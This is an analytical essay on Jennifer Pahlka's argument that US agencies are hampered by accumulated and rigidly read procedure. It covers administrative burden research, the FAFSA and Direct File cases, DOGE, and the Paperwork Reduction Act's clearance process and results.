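# Jennifer Pahlka on administrative burden, the Paperwork Reduction Act and the build-up of procedure in US government

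## Pahlka's work and the idea of administrative burden

Jennifer Pahlka is an American writer and government reformer. Her central claim is that US public agencies fail at their tasks largely because lawmakers and officials keep adding rules and procedures and seldom remove any. She came to the subject through technology, first founding Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments build better digital services. She later served as deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, where she helped set up the US Digital Service, a federal unit of engineers and designers. In 2020 she co-led the team that California's governor appointed to deal with a backlog of unemployment claims. Her book *Recoding America* came out in 2023. She is a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and sits on the board of the Recoding America Fund, which she helped launch in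 October 2025 to pay for government reform. The fund's target is $120 million over six years, according to FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government*. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, an interview from the first half of 2026, Pahlka said the fund had just under $40 million.

The fund exists to build state capacity, meaning a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. A state can pass a generous unemployment insurance law, for example, but lack the capacity to pay claims on time. Pahlka and Greenway (2025) take their examples from recent headlines, including a US Navy that cannot build ships and a "fast-tracked" power project that won approval after 17 years. They blame outdated structures and processes, and say explicitly that public servants do not lack diligence. In an interview with the newsletter Statecraft, Pahlka listed the only ways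 she sees to build capacity: get more of the right people, focus them on the right things, and burden them less. Much of her writing on procedure concerns this burden on public servants, whereas the best-known academic work on burden starts with the public.

### What an application costs

The field's vocabulary comes from the sociologist Pamela Herd and the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan. *Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan 2018) divides the costs people bear when they deal with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Applying for food stamps involves all three. For a mother whose employer has cut her hours, the learning costs include finding out that people with jobs can qualify, whether her income is low enough, and where to apply. Filling in the form, collecting pay stubs and sitting through an interview are compliance costs. The psychological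 costs include the worry that one missing document will leave her without money for groceries, and the shame some recipients feel at the checkout.

Nearly everyone entitled to Social Security or Medicare receives it. For Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, Herd and Moynihan put the share at 40 to 60 percent. Gaps like this don't prove that paperwork is the cause, since some people may skip a benefit that is worth little to them. Experiments provide stronger evidence. In one that the book describes, researchers helped families complete the FAFSA, the federal form for student aid, and college enrollment rose by 29 percent.

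In a harsher case, Arkansas added a work-reporting rule to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, hoping to raise employment. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) report in *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* that employment did not rise and more than 18,000 people lost coverage. By one estimate they cite, about 95 percent of the people affected were already working or should have been exempt. Many had never heard of the rule, and others tried to comply but could not manage the online-only reporting system.

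Some economists defend hassle as an "ordeal" that screens out people who do not much need the help. That works only if the hassle is no harder for needy people than for others, and it is often harder for them. The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in 2019 that when the Social Security Administration closed field offices, people with lower incomes and less education tended to lose access. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How administrative burdens undermine public programs* (2023), Herd complained that federal programs track fraud much better than they track the eligible people who never get through the process, so nobody can compare the two. She does not want to abolish eligibility checks.

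### Welfare and voting

Pahlka also argues that poor service damages democracy. She relies on the political scientist Joe Soss, who found that experience with means-tested welfare (aid reserved for people below an income limit) makes people less likely to vote. In work published in 1999 and 2000, Soss compared people on cash welfare with people on Social Security disability insurance. Welfare clients dealt with officials who had wide and often demeaning power over them. They concluded that government in general did not listen to people like them, and they took less part in politics.

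Turnout among people on benefits is low. Chizeck, Fong and colleagues, in *Political Underrepresentation Among Public Benefits Recipients*, linked benefit records to the voter file in a large Pennsylvania county and found that 45 percent of recipients voted in 2020, against 84 percent of other residents. Poverty, age and education could account for much of that gap. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes from existing research that receiving benefits raises turnout, especially among vulnerable groups. Joshua Clinton and Michael Sances found in 2018 that after states expanded Medicaid, registration and turnout rose in counties with many newly eligible residents, compared with similar counties just across the state line.

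The way officials run a program may explain the conflict. Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, used a survey of low-income families to test whether people on welfare would have voted less anyway, and concluded that this did not explain the effect. Cash welfare with work requirements and time limits reduced participation, while programs that treated recipients fairly and gave them a say could increase it.

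A newer article, *Administrative Burden's Mass Political Effects* (2025), extends the idea from recipients to whole counties. It uses an index of how burdensome each state made Medicaid and tracks changes over time, with the Affordable Care Act's rollout in 2014 as the turning point. Its differences-in-differences method compares the change in turnout where burden changed with the change elsewhere. Turnout in national elections was 1.14 percentage points lower at the highest level of burden than at the lowest, after adjustment for Medicaid expansion and for how hard each state made it to vote. The effect is small, but most residents of a county are not on Medicaid, and county totals cannot show which people didn't vote. Soss's finding still holds in a narrower form than "welfare lowers voting", because the harm seems to come more from how recipients are treated than from the benefit itself.

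### Burden on the public and burden on agencies

Herd and Moynihan use "administrative burden" to mean the burden on applicants. Agencies face a different burden, which is the time and effort public servants spend on approvals, reports and compliance before they can act. People in the debate easily confuse the two, partly because one often produces the other.

Pahlka's favorite example is New Jersey's unemployment insurance, which runs on 7,119 pages of active regulations. These burden the staff first. A few experienced employees can work through them in a quiet year, but in a crisis claims may rise ten or twenty times over, and the state cannot train enough new people to keep up. The burden then falls on people who have lost their jobs and are waiting for checks. Reducing the burden can help both staff and the public. Code for America helped Minnesota automate renewals of health coverage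 and reports that caseworkers' time per renewal fell from 70 minutes to 12, while nearly 100,000 people kept their insurance. Its figures don't show how many of those people would have kept it anyway.

But cutting one burden can also raise the other. Herd and Moynihan recommend that, where possible, the state take over work it now gives to applicants. For instance, an eligibility worker could look up an applicant's citizenship in a government database so that the applicant doesn't have to produce a birth certificate. This reduces the applicant's burden but gives the worker one more thing to check.

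Wisconsin once did the opposite. To find out whether people on public health insurance could get coverage through their jobs, the state made recipients get confirmation from their employers. About 17 percent lost their insurance, Moynihan told the Niskanen Center. This was unintended, and the state eventually reversed course. A reformer who wanted only to reduce an agency's workload might well have approved of the requirement.

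### Design or neglect

The subtitle of Herd and Moynihan's *Administrative Burden*, *Policymaking by Other Means*, sums up their best-known thesis, that politicians often use paperwork to reach goals they would rather not pursue openly. In their starkest example, from the 1930s, the State Department told its consuls in Germany to issue visas for no more than a tenth of the immigration quota. Demands for financial guarantees and police records kept Jewish refugees out without any public decision to bar them.

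In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Herd said that policymakers intend some of the unequal effects of burdens but not others. She recalled lawmakers who argued openly that a tax credit for low-paid workers should not be too easy to get. She also pointed out that about 70 percent of eligible people receive food stamps in liberal California, against more than 90 percent in Wisconsin, and attributed the gap to California letting each county run the program its own way.

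Pahlka attributes the loss of state capacity mainly to neglect. When ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider suggested that opponents of government had deliberately eroded it, she replied, "It's primarily the laziness of not cleaning up our messes." In her account, legislators think that success means adding rules and mandates, which then accumulate. She also describes a "cascade of rigidity," in which each level of a hierarchy reads a flexible law more strictly than the level above it.

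She makes an exception for Medicaid work requirements, which Congress wrote into its 2025 budget law. She said they are "deliberately designed to make the system operate poorly" and called friction a terrible way to ration scarce money. She distinguished them from rules that make things worse by accident, though those have defenders too. Pahlka said she had once believed that a bad rule would go away as soon as someone showed how dumb it was, but 15 years of work had taught her that "there are constituencies for every dumb thing."

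Herd and Moynihan use tax filing to show what such a constituency can do. The Internal Revenue Service already holds enough information to fill in the returns of an estimated 40 percent of taxpayers. California tried pre-filling returns, and people who used the system liked it. Intuit, which sells TurboTax, then spent heavily to oppose the idea, including $13 million on federal lobbying. A company can have a strong interest in keeping a form tedious even if nobody designed it to be that way.

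In cases like this the two accounts are close, and some of their remaining differences are over definitions. Herd and Moynihan treat a failure to remove an outdated burden as a political choice, so a rule that Pahlka would put down to neglect can count as a choice for them. Pahlka describes how burdens can arise without malice or laziness, when legislators who cannot agree on what a program is for agree on its rules instead and the agency is stuck with administering them.

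Schneider guessed that a government could clear away 80 percent of the burden without a political fight. Pahlka said he might be right, but warned that vested interests had a hold on some of that 80 percent too. She offered no administrative remedy for work requirements, saying that voters would have to reject them.

Herd and Moynihan (2023), in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality*, reviewed 30 years of the American safety net and found that burdens in most means-tested programs had fallen on average. Inequality in burden still grew, because government delivered more of its help through the tax system and private providers, which are harder for poor people to navigate. The average fall in burdens counts against any account in which procedure only accumulates, at least for applicants, but it does not show whether procedure has grown for government staff.

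### Moynihan and Pahlka in discussion

Pahlka's use of this research seems limited. In the ChinaTalk interview, she speaks of "enormous amounts of administrative burden" in unemployment insurance but names neither Herd nor Moynihan. Elizabeth Linos, a professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, moderated a discussion there between Pahlka and Moynihan. According to Selker (2026), in *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, they agreed on much of the diagnosis. Moynihan recalled having no idea how to complete a stack of immigration forms, despite his PhD in public administration. Pahlka described an "over-proceduralized bureaucracy" at every level of government, and Moynihan agreed that the growth of rules limits what government can get done.

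In Geyiktepe's summary of the event for the Kennedy School, Moynihan says that burdens are often strategic, while Pahlka describes well-intentioned guardrails that have built up over decades until the system is too complex to run. Moynihan also warns that the new work requirements would burden state administrators as well as families. This reverses the New Jersey story, since a burden that politicians aim at the public also becomes a burden on the agency that must check everyone's work hours.

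They differed more sharply over politics. Moynihan said he feared that the country was sliding toward a form of authoritarianism centered on control of the bureaucracy, and that people would confuse honest criticism of government's failings with the broader attack on it. Pahlka said she shared his concern about broken norms. But she reported that many civil servants had hoped DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, would take a sledgehammer to the rules that kept them from serving the public, "and we didn't get it." She thought the discussion had moved too quickly to rebuilding. She first wanted "further dismantling the administrative state in service of state capacity," a phrase she admitted was provocative.

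## How procedure builds up and hardens inside agencies

Pahlka bases her call for more dismantling on a two-part account of how agencies became so slow. Process accretion is growth in the number of rules, while the cascade of rigidity is the hardening of existing rules. The two need different remedies, because repealing some rules does little good if staff keep reading the rest in the strictest possible way.

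### 7,119 pages

Pahlka's standard example of how procedure builds up is the 7,119 pages of unemployment rules in New Jersey. It comes from Robert Asaro-Angelo, the state's labor commissioner, who brought the regulations in boxes when legislators called him in to explain a backlog of claims. His testimony of March 2022, *New Jersey Labor Commissioner Robert Asaro-Angelo's Prepared Remarks*, describes "over 7,000 pages handed down to us by the federal government." Pahlka described them as the state's rules in an interview with UX Magazine and as federal rules in an interview with Big Think. The difference matters because New Jersey cannot repeal federal rules. For comparison, Asaro-Angelo showed the legislators the 77 pages of rules for a state pandemic aid program and the 437 pages for a US Treasury one.

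Pahlka likens the build-up of procedure to plaque on teeth that nobody cleans off. Unemployment insurance has a lot of this procedure, partly because the program dates from the Social Security Act of 1935.

Many of these rules need a person to apply them, which is a problem in a crisis. New Jersey received 7,910 new unemployment claims in the week ending March 6, 2020, according to Evermore's *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (2023). Two weeks later it received 155,454, almost 20 times as many. Claimants must also certify every week that they still qualify, and an answer that raises doubt stops the payment until an agent has reviewed it. In May 2020 more than 40,000 workers a week were giving such answers. The state's programmers wrote a process that cleared them automatically, but the US Department of Labor made New Jersey stop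 using it in late 2021. Asaro-Angelo counted over 2 million such answers from eligible people during the pandemic. His agents served about 9,600 claimants each in 2020, up from 4,500 the year before, but this roughly twofold increase was much smaller than the jump in new claims.

Old rules can also get in the way of new ones. In an essay first published in *The Digitalist Papers*, Pahlka (2024) gives the example of a 2021 executive order that told federal agencies to plan for racial equity. Two years later, Jennifer King, Daniel Ho and colleagues examined 25 agencies and found that 21 had reported serious trouble getting the data they needed. Pahlka largely attributes this to earlier safeguards, including the Privacy Act of 1974 and the Paperwork Reduction Act, each of which had a sensible purpose when Congress passed it.

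Still, a page count from a single day is a crude measure because it doesn't show how fast the pages accumulated, and a commissioner facing criticism had good reason to blame the federal government. New Jersey also improved its service while the federal rules stayed in place. Evermore reports that staff redesigned their messages to people with disputed claims and raised the response rate from 60 to 80 percent. They also replaced a notoriously confusing question about whether claimants were "able and available" for work with "Can you start full-time work immediately?" The legal test had not changed, and staff had always been free to ask about it in plain English. Evermore warns that agencies easily come to protect convoluted wording because they believe the law requires it.

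### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka's fullest example of how procedure hardens is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which governs how agencies protect software and data from hackers. Agencies have a menu of about 300 security measures, called controls. In theory, a team of developers picks the controls that suit its system and concentrates on building and testing those.

But the team cannot launch without approval. Even a simple website needs sign-offs from several layers of managers, and hardly anyone above the team knows enough to say which controls matter. A manager who approves a shorter list has to trust people who may work in another building and whose work is unfamiliar. If hackers later break in, it will look as though the agency skimped, however good the team's reasons were for leaving out controls 210 to 244. Compliance officers, who are rewarded for caution,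 also push for the full list. Pahlka calls this a "vetocracy", in which a tailored plan needs everybody's approval and one objection can send the team back to the full list.

So the team implements all 300 controls and documents that it has done so. This adds months, sometimes years, to the schedule and takes time away from testing, which does more for security than a completed checklist. Everyone involved has acted reasonably given their position. Pahlka says FISMA is a fine law as written but makes government systems less secure in practice.

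Pahlka's description of the incentives is convincing, but her evidence for it is weaker. She relies on what technologists in government report, and she does not count how often teams get to choose their controls or compare breaches.

Hiring follows a similar pattern. Since the Pendleton Act of 1883, reformers have tried to award federal jobs for skill rather than connections. In 2017 a young security researcher named Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, and the team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job. A human resources officer rejected him because he could not match the programming languages on Cable's résumé to the job description. When the team intervened, Cable was told to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and come back. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in, so a process meant to end favoritism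 left him dependent on contacts inside the government. Merit rules allow people outside human resources to review résumés, though many in government think they don't. The US Digital Service and the government's personnel office have since tried letting experts assess candidates, and Pahlka says the hires were better.

### Folk law

The belief that only human resources staff may read a résumé is close to what Pahlka calls "folk law," a rule that people mistake for law. Her example in the UX Magazine interview is the Internal Revenue Service's fax machines, which employees reportedly think they cannot legally get rid of. She guesses that a 1980s memo asked for a highly secure way to send certain information, somebody decided this meant fax, and everyone then forgot where the idea came from.

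She also retells a story from her colleague Marina Nitze about an office that kept producing carbon copies because it believed another agency insisted on them. When Nitze asked the other agency, staff there said they hated the copies and thought the first office insisted on sending them.

Congress cannot repeal a folk law because there is no actual law to repeal. Somebody has to trace the belief to its source and show colleagues that they are free to stop following it. Pahlka thinks language models are well suited to that search. Lawyers may not be much help. If an official asks whether the fax machines can be removed, they may answer that no document permits it, even though no document requires the machines either.

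### Eleven years of procurement

Government technology purchasing is a good test of this, because an agency either ends up with a working system or doesn't. When Pahlka arrived at California's Employment Development Department in the summer of 2020, it had been trying to buy a new system for eleven years. Many of its 5,000 employees understood the request for proposals, but only a handful understood individual pieces of the existing technology, and nobody understood how the pieces worked together.

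New Jersey had similar trouble to California. It issued its own request for proposals in 2005 and brought in a major technology firm in 2008, but Evermore found the old systems still running in 2023. She cites an estimate by 18F, then a federal technology consultancy, that only 13 percent of major government technology overhauls succeed.

Pahlka traces the problem to a decision that made sense at the time. In the 1990s a federal task force saw agencies paying heavily for custom software when they could have bought something off the shelf, and concluded that buying was the skill government needed. That view shaped the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, as We the Builders' *What is procurement* recounts from her work. Agencies became experts in buying, but many lost the ability to judge what they had bought. The Niskanen Center's *How to save a billion dollars* describes a typical project in which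 one vendor wins most of the budget and then spends six months or more "gathering requirements," usually without a clear idea of how the old system works.

The eleven-year figure does not by itself show that procurement rules caused the delay. Evermore also blames inadequate funding, overworked staff and, in some multistate projects that failed, a change of political leadership.

### The student aid form and Direct File

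Pahlka compares two federal agencies. In 2024 the IRS piloted Direct File, a free online tool for filing tax returns, which a team from inside government developed. In a survey of users, 90 percent rated their experience excellent or above average and 86 percent said it had increased their trust in the IRS. The Department of Education botched the launch of a simplified FAFSA, the federal student aid form. At one point it lost track of 70,000 emails from undocumented parents containing documents their children needed to qualify. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed the delay and glitches for a drop of 432,000 applications, or 3 percent. Among first-time applicants the drop was 9 percent.

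Pahlka concludes that the IRS focused on its capacity to deliver, while the Department of Education focused on the politics of student loans. She adds that the department used rigid, traditional contracts even though it had the flexibility to do otherwise, which would make this an example of the cascade.

The IRS had the easier task, though. Direct File handled about 141,000 returns in its first year, all from taxpayers who had chosen to try it, while around 17 million students fill in a FAFSA. It is fairer to compare the FAFSA launch with the next year's launch, which took place under the same statute.

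Jeremy Singer, the president of the College Board, took charge of repairing the FAFSA in June 2024. In Statecraft's *When FAFSA Broke, They Called This Guy*, he describes four main vendors who worked on separate systems and emailed each other things that belonged in a shared one. The department could not verify the vendors' progress reports, and the FAFSA was nobody's main job. Singer persuaded the White House to give up the traditional October 1 opening. His team tested the form on a few hundred students, then thousands, then tens of thousands, fixing rarer faults each time, and opened it to everyone in November.

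According to the Department of Education's *Getting Government Technology Right*, more than 14 million students had submitted that year's form by September 2025, over 11 percent more than at the same point in the disastrous year before. The post credits technical leaders brought in by the Trump administration, but the repaired form opened two months before Trump took office. NASFAA's *ED Opens Second Phase of 2027-28 FAFSA Beta Testing* shows that staged testing has continued. ABC News' *'We've simplified it'* (2026) reported that the department released the form in September 2026, earlier than ever.

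The same law produced a fiasco one year and a working form the next, so the written rules cannot have been the main constraint. Expertise, leadership and how officials read the rules mattered more. The rules still did some harm, because Congress had written details of the form into the statute, including guidance for homeless applicants that every student had to see. Many students with homes found this guidance confusing, but the team could not legally remove it.

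Singer also had freedom that few officials have. The College Board still paid his salary, and he could invite the White House to fire him. Direct File's developers had a harder time. In *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Pahlka said they were surrounded by ten times as much "stop energy," meaning people and rules able to halt them, as they had "go energy." The ratio is a figure of speech, but bad rules can make an agency's work much harder even when the agency delivers good results.

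The IRS published Direct File's software as open source and then did not offer the service in the 2026 filing season. The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* says that Direct File worked "and yet it didn't change the IRS." The service ended because of a political decision, not because of accretion or the cascade.

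### Removing rules

Pahlka wants governments to remove rules as routinely as they add them. She pairs this with what she calls enablement, which means asking what an agency needs to deliver and removing whatever stops it. When staff in a congressional office asked her which mandates would force a certain agency to perform better, she pointed out that decades of mandates had not worked and suggested they ask what was holding it back. The agency turned out to have almost no say over its spending, and the staff agreed to consider a fund it could use more flexibly.

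Some rules are easy to remove. Pahlka's colleagues at Recoding America, for example, are helping two states find rules that require an ink signature for no good reason. Most of the 7,119 pages will be harder to cut, because somebody can defend almost every safeguard on its own. Pahlka calls refusing to weigh the safeguards' combined burden "trade-off denial."

Her precedent is "work simplification," a practice she associates with the Eisenhower administration. The Bureau of the Budget, the forerunner of OMB, gave low-level managers free training in streamlining their own offices. They learned to chart who did which tasks, follow a piece of paper through each step, and count the work. Kevin Hawickhorst has revived interest in the practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *TWI versus Gulick* (2025), he describes how Treasury Secretary John Snyder applied it at the IRS, modernizing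 the agency's technology while cracking down on corruption. In a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, Hawickhorst says the program lasted for decades. He thinks it worked because the Bureau trained the managers "while nobody else particularly cared."

The method suits some of the problems Pahlka describes better than others. A supervisor with a process chart could have found the carbon copies quickly. But supervisors cannot remove federal regulations or statutes, so the method would have done little about New Jersey's boxes.

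### DOGE

DOGE had more power to clear away rules than any recent group of reformers, but Pahlka complains that it hardly used that power. In a June 2025 post, which The Jackpot's *What DOGE Didn't Do* reprints at length, she wrote, "They cut the workforce without cutting the work." New software was supposed to replace some of the people who left, but DOGE built little of it. Agencies still needed many months to get permission to launch a website. In *The Economic Legacy of DOGE*, Politano (2026) calls the staff reduction the largest peacetime cut to the federal workforce in modern US history and says DOGE missed its budget goals anyway.

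Pahlka sees a repeat of the 1990s, when the Clinton administration's "reinventing government" program was meant to simplify hiring and purchasing rules so that agencies could manage with fewer people. John Kamensky, who helped lead the program, said "Congress ate dessert first," meaning that it cut the jobs without simplifying the rules. Much of the work moved to contractors.

In KFF Health News' *She Co-Founded the Office That Became DOGE. Now, She Sees 'Irresponsible Transformation.'*, Pahlka credits DOGE with recognizing that government depends too heavily on contractors. She also thinks it made civil servants somewhat less afraid of risk. In the same interview, weeks after DOGE began, she called its cuts "very indiscriminate."

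The office that runs the FAFSA lost staff to layoffs but kept its duties. A later GAO report found that staff then failed to check whether student loan servicers were keeping accurate records and giving borrowers correct information. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, summarizes the findings in *GAO Report Shows ED Layoffs Resulted in Scaled Back Oversight* (2026). This supports Pahlka's criticism of DOGE, but it also shows that some of the work she would like to see cut protects people.

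### The defense of procedure

Rules against favoritism exist because politicians once handed out government jobs to their supporters, and purchasing rules exist partly because officials can steer contracts to friends. Lawyers tend to argue that strict procedure makes unelected agencies legitimate and stops special interests from capturing them. The best-known reply from Pahlka's side is *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) by Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Bagley accepts that procedure can help with both, but argues that an agency also loses legitimacy when it cannot do its job, and that well-funded interests are often best placed to exploit hearings, comment periods and lawsuits.

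GAO took the opposite view of the FAFSA. Its *Gaps in Federal Student Aid Contract Oversight and System Testing* (2025) found that the student aid office had procedures for monitoring its contractor but did not fully follow them. Staff did not verify the contractor's performance data, some lacked training in the development method they were supposed to oversee, and testers could not trace their tests to the system's requirements. On this reading, the office needed to follow more procedure. Singer told Statecraft that GAO's advice would have led to a much larger disaster, and that its reviewers wanted old documents from the people he needed for the next launch.

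Yet GAO and Singer both think that nobody was properly checking the vendors. GAO would fix this with certified staff and a monitoring plan, while Singer would use 15 or 20 senior engineers who understand the system. I would not expect a monitoring plan to achieve much if the person using it can't tell good code from bad.

 

Procedure also restrains the people at the top. In early 2025 the Trump administration fired probationary employees in large groups, saying they had performed poorly. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding* reports that a federal judge ruled that 24,000 of them should get their jobs back, and notes that the law calls for individual reviews and explanations. The administration appealed, and the Supreme Court gave it temporary relief in some of these disputes. Pahlka told Conversations with Tyler that lawsuits move so slowly that the harm is done before they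 finish. That is a fair criticism of the courts, but without the rule on individual reviews the employees would have had a much weaker case.

Pahlka says she believes in safeguards in "the right number and size," and she wants officials to ask whether each one works. She told UX Magazine that staff in California's unemployment program stepped up antifraud measures that blocked honest claimants and did nothing to prevent fraud, which she agrees was high. Auditors mostly checked whether staff had followed the procedure.

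Pahlka would rather hold agencies accountable for results. The economist Tyler Cowen, who hosts Conversations with Tyler, doubted that this would last. He argued that results are hard to measure and slow to arrive, so accountability for outcomes turns back into accountability for process, even in successful private companies. Pahlka agreed that government is especially prone to this. She proposed revising targets quickly once they stop being useful, which would be hard for the institutions she describes.

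Nearly all of her evidence comes from case studies, many of them failures she saw herself or heard about from colleagues. They show that rules can pile up and harden in the way she describes, but not how often this happens or how much it costs. Successes are no easier to generalize from. One of the architects of Direct File helped review a decade of government digital projects, hoping for obvious lessons, and reported in *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?* (Can We Still Govern?) that "there are no patterns."

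## The Paperwork Reduction Act and the case for repealing it

The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) is Pahlka's chief example of a law that does the opposite of what Congress intended. This example is easier to test than most of her others, because the government publishes yearly estimates of the hours Americans spend on federal paperwork.

The Act aims to keep the burden of federal forms and surveys as low as possible and to make the information they gather as useful as possible. An agency needs approval from OIRA, a small office within the White House budget office (OMB), before it asks ten or more "persons" identical questions. Companies and states count as persons, and even voluntary surveys need approval.

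The ten-person threshold comes from the Federal Reports Act of 1942. In 1938, President Roosevelt worried about the number of reports agencies demanded from business, and when a federal board asked for comments, small firms sent in many angry complaints. The 1942 law allowed the Bureau of the Budget to block duplicate or unnecessary questionnaires. Alexander Mechanick, a Niskanen Center analyst who once worked at OIRA, recounts the law's failures in *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Mechanick 2025). The law did not cover tax forms, and for more than a decade one department made states write detailed welfare plans without ever submitting the forms for approval.

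Congress passed the PRA in 1980 with almost no opposition outside the agencies. The act created OIRA because critics thought OMB had neglected the job of controlling paperwork. A 1995 rewrite added a 60-day public comment period and kept the existing 30-day one, a small example of how procedure builds up.

### Clearance

Clearance, meaning OIRA's approval of an information collection, now works like this:

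| Step | Time under the Act |
|---|---|
| The agency drafts the form, estimates its burden and reviews it internally | No limit |
| The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register and takes comments | 60 days |
| The agency considers the comments and submits the form to OIRA | No limit |
| The agency publishes a second notice while OIRA reviews the form | At least 30 days |
| OIRA approves or rejects the form | Within 60 days of submission |
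| The approval expires, and the agency starts again if it still needs the form | After three years at most |

The fixed periods add up to about four months. Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar at Rutgers who interviewed officials for a 2012 study, found that the whole process usually took six to nine months. Much of the difference comes from agencies' own layers of approval, which Mechanick says often cause more delay than the comment periods. OIRA can also overrun its deadline, since no court will enforce it. In an emergency it can approve a form without public comment, but only for 180 days.

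Few people comment on the 60-day notices. In a sample from 2004, GAO estimated that 7 percent of the notices had drawn any comments, and Shapiro later found 8.7 percent.

### Burden hours

Every request must include an estimate of burden hours. The agency multiplies the number of respondents by how often they respond each year and by the average time per response, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024). If 100,000 people file a form four times a year and need 15 minutes each time, the burden is 100,000 × 4 × 0.25 = 100,000 hours a year. Dropping a question that takes one minute to answer would save almost 6,700 of those hours.

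The time per response is often uncertain. According to CRS, agencies mostly estimate it from existing data and use professional judgment when they have none. Marina Nitze, a former chief technology officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), complains in Reason's *The Paperwork Reduction Act Created a Paperwork Explosion* (2025) that agencies make the number up "out of thin air." That is too harsh as a general description, but in 2018 GAO found mathematical errors in some estimates.

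Nitze argues more convincingly that the clearance process can be out of proportion to the burden it reviews. The Interior Department had to get clearance for an online portal for reporting sandhill crane counts, even though the total estimated burden was 11 hours.

### Usability testing

Usability testing means watching a few likely users try a form or website to find out what confuses them. Many officials assumed that a test with a dozen people needed clearance under the Act, because it resembled asking questions of ten or more members of the public. This discouraged agencies from finding out which parts of their forms were burdensome, even though the Act was meant to reduce that burden.

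Almost no veterans applied for VA health care online, and the department concluded that veterans did not use the internet. Nitze's team visited some. One, Dominic, used the internet without difficulty but compared the application to "a back door that's blocked with spikes and IEDs." The team designed a simpler form and had him try it. In later tests, many veterans gave up when the form asked for their adjusted gross income, so the team worked on getting the figure from the IRS instead. People regularly warned the team that it was breaking the law by talking to veterans.

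OIRA had long held, including in a 2016 memo, that the Act generally does not cover direct observation or unscripted conversation, but some agency officials still insisted on clearance. In a 2023 interview that Mechanick cites, Pahlka said this had recently happened to research already under way at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Mechanick sees this as an example of the cascade of rigidity, because officials have far more to fear from wrongly exempting a project than from sending it through needless clearance.

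In 2024 OIRA tried again, this time with help from the US Digital Service. *A win for good government and commonsense* (Bain and Pahlka, 2024) describes how the two offices showed early drafts of new guidance to the agency staff who would have to apply it and asked what they thought it meant. The staff did not think it clearly authorized them to test without approval. This surprised the drafters, who had intended it to, and they completely changed the wording over several rounds.

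The final memo, *Supporting Usability Testing Through Paperwork Reduction Act Flexibilities* (Revesz 2024), allows staff to watch any number of people use a form and ask them questions such as "What would you do next?" Revesz, OIRA's administrator, relied on OMB's power to decide that certain items do not count as "information" under the Act. Agencies still need clearance to publish statistics from the answers, use them to decide someone's benefits, or develop a survey.

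According to the memo, an agency can respond to the results by changing a form's layout or making minor wording edits without asking OIRA. Larger changes that keep the form's purpose need OIRA's approval, which often takes only days. If an agency describes its testing plans in its original request, OIRA will use this same process for most changes that result from the tests.

The guidance seems to have survived the change of administration, since the government's online guide to the Act, *Additional PRA resources*, still listed it in March 2026. Nitze calls the guidance "meaningless progress" because agencies were still submitting user research plans to OIRA in April 2025. But five months is a short time to change habits, and some of those plans may have needed approval. For example, the Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* concerns usability tests for a version of the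 Current Population Survey that people fill in themselves, and survey development still needs clearance. A more lasting weakness is that guidance does not bind the courts, and a future administrator could withdraw it.

### Pahlka's argument for repeal

In November 2024 Bain and Pahlka asked Congress to update the Act. By April 2025 Pahlka wanted it repealed. She made the case in two posts titled "Why the Paperwork Reduction Act needs to go" in her newsletter, *Eating Policy* (Pahlka, 2025). She argues that a government with fewer workers must choose the most important work for them, and that the Act keeps them doing 1990s-era paperwork. She adds that the United States is the only country that has tried to reduce burden this way, and that the approach has not worked. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of the debate, she and Nitze would both end central review and build up agencies'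 ability to design good forms.

The argument for repeal based on staff time is weaker than it looks. Shapiro put the cost of official time and publication fees at only $7 million to $10 million a year in 2012. Delay probably does much more harm, because agencies postpone useful questions or never ask them. Mechanick, who opposes repeal, thinks this harm is "likely immense" but hard to quantify.

Pahlka's claim about other countries remains untested. In their papers on the Act, Mechanick and Nitze don't compare it with foreign systems. Even if the US is alone in this, that doesn't make the Act a mistake. Her claim that the Act has not worked matters more, and there is evidence on it.

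### Evidence on the Act's results

In 1995 federal agencies estimated that their paperwork took the public about 7 billion hours a year. Congress set goals that would have cut this to about 4.6 billion by September 2001. Koontz (2005), testifying for GAO in *Paperwork Reduction Act*, reported that the total had instead risen to 7.6 billion by that date and was just under 8 billion in 2004. Sunstein (2024), a law professor who once ran OIRA, gives a figure of 9.78 billion for 2015. The Cicero Institute's *Restoring the Lost Promise of a Paperwork Budget*, written during Trump's first term, puts the figure at about 11.3 billion.

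The Act missed its goals, but these totals do not show that it had no effect, because nobody knows how high they would be without OIRA. The IRS accounted for about 78 percent of the hours in 2004. That year new statutes added 119 million hours, while agencies' own actions removed 97 million. Congress has since created new programs that need forms, including those under the Affordable Care Act.

OIRA now rarely turns a request down. The Cicero Institute calculates that OIRA disapproved 1.35 percent of requests under George H.W. Bush and 0.04 percent in Trump's first term, and attributes the decline partly to OIRA losing about half its staff. Rejections are an incomplete measure of OIRA's scrutiny because it often negotiates changes to requests.

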